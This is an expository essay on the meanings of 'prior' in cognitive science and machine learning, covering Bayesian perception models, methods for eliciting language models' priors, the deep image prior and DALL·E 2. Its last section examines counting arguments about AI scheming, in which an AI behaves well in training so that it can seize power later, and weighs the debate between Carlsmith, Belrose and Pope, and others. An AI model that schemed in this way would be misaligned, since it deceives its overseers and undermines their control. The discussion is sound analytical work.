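Even in a simple Bayesian model, a person's estimates may not determine their prior. Suppose a person judges the length of a line from a quick glance, and that the prior and the error in the glance both follow normal curves, with standard deviations s and e. As with the drug's effect earlier, the estimate lies a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the way from the prior's mean to the reading, so only the ratio of the two variances matters. The estimate is 80% of the way to the reading whether s is 2 and e is 1 or s is 10 and e is 5. A person with a narrow prior and accurate vision can therefore make the same estimate from a given reading as a person with a broad prior and poor vision.

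A researcher can tell the two cases apart by repeating the same line. The readings vary with a standard deviation of e, so the estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 in one case and 4 in the other. This works only if the researcher can account for other sources of variation, such as an unsteady hand.

The decision rule, by which a person turns the posterior into a single answer, is also unknown. It makes no difference in this example because the mean, median and peak of a normal curve are the same, but for other curves they generally differ. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) show in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* that when every trial has the same small amount of sensory noise, a researcher can recover how precisely people perceive each stimulus but cannot separate their prior from their decision rule.

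Suppose that people perceive vertical lines with half the error of oblique ones, consider all angles equally likely, and answer with the mean of the posterior. A researcher who assumed that they answer with the median would infer that they consider vertical lines 0.71 times as likely as oblique ones, and one who assumed that they answer with the peak would infer 0.35 times. By Hahn and colleagues' formula, all three combinations of prior and answering rule fit the behaviour equally well, so more trials of the same kind would not distinguish them.

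Varying the noise usually does help. If a researcher shows some lines more briefly or with less contrast, different combinations of prior and decision rule predict different changes in the errors. The researcher does not need to know how much noise each display adds. The proof covers small amounts of noise and a common family of decision rules, though simulations suggest that the method works more widely. Researchers can also change the prior, as in the experiment that used touch to shift people's assumption about where light comes from.

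### The charge of "just-so stories"

Some psychologists think this flexibility undermines much of the field. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many Bayesian accounts of the mind are "just-so stories", because modellers can explain almost any behaviour as optimal if they can choose the prior, the likelihood and the decision rule after seeing the data. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had complained in 2011 that many of these models ignore how the mind works. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013) blamed "post hoc practices" for making the approach look more successful than it is.

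Bayesian modellers reply that their models describe what the mind computes, not how. Griffiths and Kalish had already taken this position in 2007. In their account, the prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as memory limits and experience from other areas of life, so they warn against reading it as a set of innate constraints on language.

This is a reasonable answer to Jones and Love, because a theory of what people compute can be useful without a theory of the mechanism. It does not answer Bowers and Davis, because such a theory can still be a just-so story if the modeller chose its parts to fit the data.

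The best defence is to fix the parts of the model in advance, which the 2006 study did to varying degrees. For lifespans, the modellers took the prior from public records and adjusted nothing to fit the answers. For pharaohs, they corrected the prior after the first model failed, but based the correction on a separate question put to different students. For time spent on hold, they had no agreed real-world distribution, so they tried three types of curve and kept the one that best fitted the answers, a power law with a γ of 2.43. The model's success with lifespans is therefore good evidence for a prior, but its fit to the waiting times provides hardly any.

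A prior fitted to people's behaviour is more convincing if it also predicts answers left out of the fitting. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, tested this with a game in which people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate whether other numbers belong to the same set. His model uses a language model to propose rules in English and Bayes' rule to weigh them. Tuning the prior over rules to people's ratings improved the model's predictions of held-out ratings. When he expressed the rules as computer code, the predictions were much worse, even with a tuned prior. The prior he recovered is therefore over English descriptions, and its success depends on that choice of hypothesis space.

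### Running the chain on GPT-4

Language models are in some ways easier to study than people, because a researcher can start as many new conversations as the budget allows. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran iterated learning on GPT-4. Each round was a new prompt containing data simulated from the previous answer, and the model's weights never changed. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question.

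One set of questions concerned how strongly a protein affects a gene. The recovered prior looked much like the one earlier experiments had found in people, though Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the two by eye. They then tested whether it helped to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of the same kind. It was only a modest improvement on a flat prior. For proteins that switch a gene on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, against 0.85 for the flat prior. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

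For another question, about coins, GPT-4 received the results of ten tosses and predicted how many heads would come up in 100 more. A program used that prediction to simulate ten tosses for GPT-4's next prediction. Most of these chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as similar chains had with people. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4's prior puts most of its probability on coins that almost always land on the same side.

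Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation. A model may just repeat the proportion it has seen, predicting 70 heads in 100 tosses after seeing 7 in 10. The simulated tosses would then eventually come up all heads or all tails, and the chain would stay there. A chain that started with 7 heads in 10 would have a 70% chance of ending at all heads. A learner with a flat prior that always chose the most probable hypothesis would behave the same way, because its posterior peaks at the observed proportion. The chain would therefore suggest a strong belief in biased coins even though the learner has no such belief.

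Cui and Yu vary the starting number, which should not affect where the chain ends if the model is sampling from a posterior. They tested six models, most of them released in 2024. With GPT-4o mini, the share of chains that ended at all heads depended on the start, as the simple explanation predicts. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended near 50% heads whatever the start, and those from Llama 3.1 70B ended towards the low end. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every start, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads, which left only one state where a chain could get stuck. When the question was about life expectancy, the starting number did not affect where any model's chains ended.

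A model that fails this test is not sampling from a posterior in the way the method requires, but passing is weaker evidence that it is. When learners always chose the more probable of two languages, the result also didn't depend on where their chain began, yet it was 0.75 for a wide range of priors. The same doubt applies to the human experiments with coins, because people who just repeated the proportion they saw would produce the same pattern.

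### Reading a prior from answer probabilities

Researchers who can see the probability that a model gives to each possible answer can estimate its prior without a chain. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) did this for three small models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*.

Their method relies on the fact that Bayes' rule becomes simple addition when one takes logarithms. Choose one answer as a reference and compare every other answer with it. Then, for each prompt,

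y = u + δ + noise,

where y is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the two answers, u is the same quantity for the prior, and δ is the evidence in the prompt. The prior is the same for every prompt, while the evidence may differ. Cheng and colleagues put a normal prior of their own on u, with mean zero and variance 1. For m prompts with a noise variance of σ², the most probable value of u is

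the sum of (y − δ) over all prompts, divided by (m + σ²).

With hundreds of prompts, this is almost exactly the average of y − δ. In a simulation with a known prior and prompts that favoured certain answers, the method recovered the prior, while an average that ignored the evidence did not. But the simulation supplied δ for each prompt, and nobody knows δ for ordinary text. In their experiments on language models, Cheng and colleagues therefore used prompts they expected to favour no answer and left δ out.

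The first experiment used a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The researchers gave each model 200 strings of random letters, described them as encrypted text, and asked for the shift, from 0 to 25. Random letters contain no clue to the shift, but no model gave all shifts equal probability. Both Gemma models favoured a few small shifts, and Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

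The second experiment used BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical question might ask which of two people in a passage, one old and one young, is forgetful, when the passage does not say. Cheng and colleagues sorted the answers into those that match the stereotype, those that go against it, and "unknown", which is the correct answer. They then estimated a separate prior for each of six topics, such as age and religion.

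These priors separate behaviours that the benchmark's usual bias score lumps together. Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion. It rarely chose "unknown" on disability, and gave substantial probability to answers both for and against the stereotype. On religion, it gave most of its probability to "unknown", with the rest leaning towards the stereotype. Gemma 3 1B often divided its probability fairly evenly between the two kinds of guess, which gives a bias score near zero even though the model is guessing about people without evidence.

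This is a useful description of the models' behaviour, but calling it a prior adds little so far. With δ left out, the method averages a model's answers, so any steady preference among answers will look like a prior. For example, a model that favoured the number 3 in reply to every question would appear to have beliefs about ciphers. To show that the distribution works as a prior, researchers would have to add evidence to the prompts and check that the answers shift as Bayes' rule predicts. Cheng and colleagues leave such prompts for future work. They say they do not assume that language models use Bayesian inference, and they describe their prior as a summary of behaviour, not an object stored in the model.

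They report narrow error bars and conclude that the data determine the priors well. But the error bars measure uncertainty about the average. With 200 prompts, they are about a fourteenth as wide as the variation from one prompt to the next, so they can be narrow even when the answers vary a good deal. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that similar behaviour in models and people does not determine which mechanism produced it. The similarity between GPT-4's priors and human ones therefore does not show that the two reason alike.

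### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Zhu and Griffiths assume that a language model handles the examples in a prompt roughly as a Bayesian would. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. On the Bayesian account, pretraining text comes from many sources and tasks, and a model has to infer which source or task the text comes from to predict the next word well. Pretraining therefore gives the model a prior over tasks, which it updates using the examples in the prompt. The proof about prior-data fitted networks explains why this could happen, although those networks are trained on tasks from a known distribution, and the tasks in internet text don't come from one.

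Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested the account by training small transformers on tasks they designed. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network received a sequence of draws and predicted the next one. The researchers trained it only on a fixed number of randomly generated urns.

A Bayesian could use either of two priors here. One gives probability only to the urns in the training set, and the other covers every possible mix of colours. Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%. After drawing five red and five white balls, a learner who considers only those urns is fairly sure that it has the second, and gives red a probability of 0.24 on the next draw. A learner with a flat prior over all mixes gives it 0.5.

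The networks' predictions matched those of one of these two learners or fell between them. Networks trained on many different urns behaved as if any mix were possible. Networks trained on an intermediate number of urns did so at first, but with longer training they behaved as if only the training urns existed. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the balance between the two learners from how well each fits the training data and how complex it is. Their formula, which has three adjustable constants, reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly without using the networks' weights. It also worked in two other kinds of task.

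This is strong evidence that in-context learning can be Bayesian. It also complicates the idea that pretraining gives a model one prior, because the same set of urns led to different priors after different amounts of training. Even someone who knew everything about a model's training data might not know which prior it would use.

The evidence is weaker for large language models. Cui and Yu's results count against the assumption that these models always sample from a posterior, but they do not refute the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian can also give a single best answer. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a more direct test. The researcher asks a model to state its prior for a simple formula, such as a straight line, and then has it make predictions with and without examples in the prompt. Fitting lines to these predictions shows which slopes the model is using. The researcher can then check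 whether the model uses the prior it stated and whether the examples shift the slopes as Bayes' rule requires. If no line fits the predictions well, the model is not using a straight line, and a prior over slopes does not describe it.

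## Errors that come from mixing the meanings

Researchers who try to measure a language model's prior are looking for a probability distribution. Elsewhere in machine learning, "prior" has come to mean almost anything that helps a system with its task. *Priors in Deep Image Restoration and Enhancement* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts more than thirty "priors" that engineers use to repair noisy, blurred or hazy pictures. It defines priors as "specific knowledge and patterns inherent to the image and video content", so a prior in this sense is a fact about pictures rather than about a learner. The list includes statistical regularities of natural images, but also techniques such as splitting a picture into frequencies before a network processes it and using one network to make extra training pictures for another.

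### The deep image prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, showed that a network can repair a picture without training on any other picture. They used a convolutional network with about two million weights, which turns a fixed block of random numbers, z, into an image. A program sets the weights θ at random, then uses gradient descent to minimise

‖f(z; θ) − x₀‖²,

the squared difference between the network's output and the noisy picture x₀. With enough steps, the network would copy x₀ exactly, noise included. But it reproduces the shapes in the picture well before it reproduces the noise, so stopping in time gives a cleaner picture than the one it was trained on. To fill in missing pixels, the program measures the difference only where pixels exist and takes the rest from the network's output.

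Ulyanov and colleagues tested this on nine colour photographs with added noise and scored the results in decibels. An increase of ten decibels means the squared error falls to a tenth. Noise of that strength gives a picture a score of about 20.2. After 1,800 steps the score was 29.2, which means roughly an eighth of the original squared error remained. Averaging the outputs of late steps and of two runs raised the score to 31.0, between those of two established methods that also need no training (30.3 and 31.4). The number of steps matters, because a picture damaged by compression looked good after 2,400 steps, but the flaws had returned by 50,000.

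Ulyanov and colleagues use "prior" to mean the network's structure. To show its effect, they trained the network to reproduce a photograph, the same photograph with noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two much faster. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports the same difference between natural images and noise. In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) found that the network learns broad patterns of light and dark before fine detail, so stopping training early works like a filter that removes fine detail.

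Ulyanov and colleagues first describe their prior as a penalty of zero for every image the network can produce and an infinite penalty for all others. That would be a hard constraint, but it would exclude very little because, as they also say, the network can produce almost any image. The useful preference comes from the network's structure together with the random starting weights, gradient descent and the decision to stop.

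A Bayesian reading does exist. Each random setting of the weights produces one image, so random weights define a distribution over images. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, proved that this distribution approaches a Gaussian process as the layers get wider, if the input is random noise. The correlation between two pixels then depends only on how far apart they are and in which direction. (Well and colleagues' objection to meta-learned weights, that a single starting point is not a distribution, does not apply, because each run draws new weights.)

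Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues then sampled from the posterior by adding random noise to each step of gradient descent. The samples did not copy the picture's noise, so early stopping was unnecessary. On their test picture, the average of the samples was cleaner than the best result from any early-stopped method. Weight decay, which finds only the peak of the posterior, did not prevent the network from copying the picture's noise. The network therefore has a prior distribution over images, but the original method does not use it according to Bayes' rule.

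### The prior in DALL·E 2 and the consciousness prior

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe the design behind DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It builds on CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, or codes, so that a picture and its caption get similar codes. One trained network, which they call the prior, takes a caption and produces the code of a picture that might go with it. Another, the decoder, turns that code into a picture. If x is the picture, y the caption and z the picture's code,

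p(x | y) = p(x | z, y) × p(z | y).

The right side looks like a likelihood multiplied by a prior, and p(z | y) is a distribution over codes before there is a picture. Relative to the caption, however, it is a posterior, because updating p(z), the distribution of codes over all pictures, on the caption would give p(z | y). Ramesh and colleagues instead trained a network on captioned pictures to produce p(z | y) directly. They do not need to update it on a picture, because CLIP calculates a picture's code exactly. The better of their two versions also generates two codes and keeps the one that more closely matches the caption, so the codes it passes on do not quite follow the distribution the network learned.

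This prior is also optional. Ramesh and colleagues compared the full system with a decoder trained to work directly from the caption's code. People judged the full system's pictures more realistic in 57% of comparisons.

*The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) uses "prior" for something further from a probability distribution. Bengio uses "consciousness" to mean attention to a few things at a time, and sets aside questions about subjective experience. A network would keep a large description of its situation, and an attention mechanism would pick out a few elements to form a "thought". Training would favour descriptions in which a few elements are enough to make a true or useful statement. For example, it is very hard to predict where every block in a falling pile will land, but much easier to predict whether the pile will fall off the table.

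Bengio presents this as a regularisation term, which is added to the loss, as in weight decay. Weight decay corresponds to a normal prior because its penalty depends only on the weights. Bengio's term would depend partly on how well the selected elements predict later observations, so it would mix the prior with the likelihood. He also left open what should train the attention mechanism. The proposal therefore has no definite Bayesian interpretation, although its underlying idea could be expressed as a prior. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list "sparsity of dependencies" among the assumptions they want to add to networks. A modeller could express this by giving higher prior probability to models in which each quantity depends on only a few others.

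### Mistaken inferences

Goyal and Bengio use the phrase "inductive biases (preferences, priors or assumptions)", as if the words were interchangeable. This does little harm in a broad survey, but readers can make mistakes if they apply a conclusion about one meaning to another.

One mistake is to assume that all priors are innate. DALL·E 2 learned its prior from captioned pictures, and Goyal and Bengio list pretraining as an inductive bias alongside convolution. The mistake is easier to make about people, because the core knowledge that Chollet calls priors is thought to be innate. The ARC Prize Foundation's phrase "innate reasoning" is an example, since children may learn some of the knowledge its tests require.

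It is also a mistake to expect enough data to override every kind of built-in structure. Goyal and Bengio suggest thinking of priors and built-in structure as "training data in disguise", which exactly describes the Beta priors in the coin examples, since real tosses eventually outweigh them, but does not describe a hard constraint. Suppose a program can fit only straight lines, and the true relation is y = x² for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with a typical error of about 0.075, and no number of further examples will reduce that error. A program that merely prefers straight lines would eventually find the curve. Goyal and Bengio's phrase invites this mistake, although they do not make it themselves, since they say that a prior's imperfections show most with large data sets.

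The deep image prior gives way even without new data, if training on a single picture goes on for long enough.

Another mistake is to treat a flat prior as the absence of built-in knowledge. A prior that is nearly flat over log-odds, for example, is a strong claim about probabilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this mistake. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints evenly around the circle, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre evenly along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint evenly inside the circle. All three choices are flat, but each contains different information about how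 chords arise.

The word "bias" can sound like error or prejudice. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell's paper on language models uses "biases" both for a preference for small cipher shifts and for stereotypes about old or disabled people. Both are steady preferences among answers, but only the stereotypes are prejudices. An inductive bias also doesn't always increase error. After ten tosses of a coin, a learner with a Beta(5, 5) prior estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 5)/20. If the coin is fair, the average squared error of this estimate is 0.006, compared with 0.025 for the observed frequency of heads. If the true chance is 0.8, the learner's estimates average only 0.65, and their average squared error is 0.027, compared with 0.016 for the observed frequency. The inductive bias is the same in both cases, but it produces a statistical bias only in the second. The observed frequency has no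 statistical bias in either case, but using it to predict the next toss still requires assuming that the chance of heads stays the same.

### Counting the possible goals of an AI

The mistake about flat priors matters in a dispute over AI safety. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI might behave well in training only to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. One argument in the report relies on counting possible goals. An AI that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because power helps with most of them and good behaviour in training is a way to get it. The argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer unless something favours the alternatives, because more goals lead to scheming.

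Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which he calls "hazy". In it, he argues only that many goals lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He does not make probabilities proportional to a count.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn. They give the case of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples perfectly. A learner that chose among these at random would get about one new sum in 20,000 right, whereas real networks generalise far better.

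Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, though ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks with an extra reward for mistakes on held-out examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both counts rest on an unjustified flat prior, over functions in one case and over goals in the other. They are right about the strict version of the argument, which uses a distribution expressing a person's ignorance about an AI's goals as if it described the inductive bias of training. A person can be completely unsure which goal training will produce even if training strongly favours one of them.

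In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger replied that one should count the ways of implementing a function, not the functions themselves. Suppose every program has 1,000 bits. If a rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs follow the rule. If a table of the training answers takes 900 bits, only 2¹⁰⁰ programs contain it, even counting every way of answering the remaining questions. Programs with the general rule outnumber those with the table by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰, so this way of counting correctly predicts that learners generalise.

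*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports measurements consistent with this reply. It estimates how likely randomly drawn weights are to land near a given trained network and behave as that network does. Poisoned networks occupied a smaller share of the possible weights than networks that generalised well. The paper calls for more research before accepting a specific version of this explanation. Also, the chance of drawing certain weights at random is not the same as the chance that training will reach them.

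The corrected count does not show whether training favours schemers. Steven Byrnes argued in a later comment that it does, because a program that takes its goal from random bits it contains is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and most random goals would lead to scheming. A schemer would also answer new test questions correctly, so networks' ability to generalise is not evidence against scheming. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, which would count against scheming if training favours fast programs, but he thinks this evidence could be extremely weak. His argument assumes that an AI has a goal stored separately from the rest of its program. Belrose and Pope reject that assumption. They regard a goal as a description of how a system behaves, and expect training to shape the behaviour directly.

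Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for the coin's chance of heads is wrong, yet one can be confident that the chance is close to 0.6. The commenter also cited a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a program was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The program learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to correct this, even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted those games. Byrnes answers that such a simple program could not have schemed in any case.

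Belrose and Pope also offer evidence about the bias of training itself. They say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle cue. The deep image prior shows a related preference, for broad patterns over fine detail. But pixels are very different from an AI's conduct, and adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse a language model's answer. Their estimate that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less therefore needs more support than the failure of the counting argument provides.

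*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between the two sides. Its author accepts that a count is some evidence, but wants people to study the process that selects an AI's goals. A critic replied that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of the space of goals under almost any description of that space. The author answered that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet natural selection has produced legs repeatedly. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design training that selects for harmlessness as reliably. The hazy argument therefore seems to give a reason to investigate scheming, but no way to estimate its probability.

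### Questions to answer when using the word

A careful writer who calls something a prior can say what it ranges over, what it comes before, where it is stored, where it came from, and whether data can revise it. The table gives these details for the deep image prior and for the flat prior in the strict counting argument.

| Question | Deep image prior | Flat prior over goals |
|---|---|---|
| Over what? | Images that the network can produce | Goals that an AI might have after training |
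| Before what? | Fitting the damaged picture | Evidence about which goals training favours |
| Stored where? | In the network's structure, the distribution of its starting weights, and the training and stopping rules | In the assumptions of the person making the argument |
| From what source? | The designers, who compared several structures and settings | The decision to count every goal equally |
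| Can data revise it? | Each new picture starts from the same prior, though long training on one picture overrides it | Yes, if someone finds evidence about how training selects goals |

The answer to the last question can depend on the method as well as the prior. In the Bayesian version of the deep image prior, running the program for longer improves the estimate of the posterior and does not override the prior.
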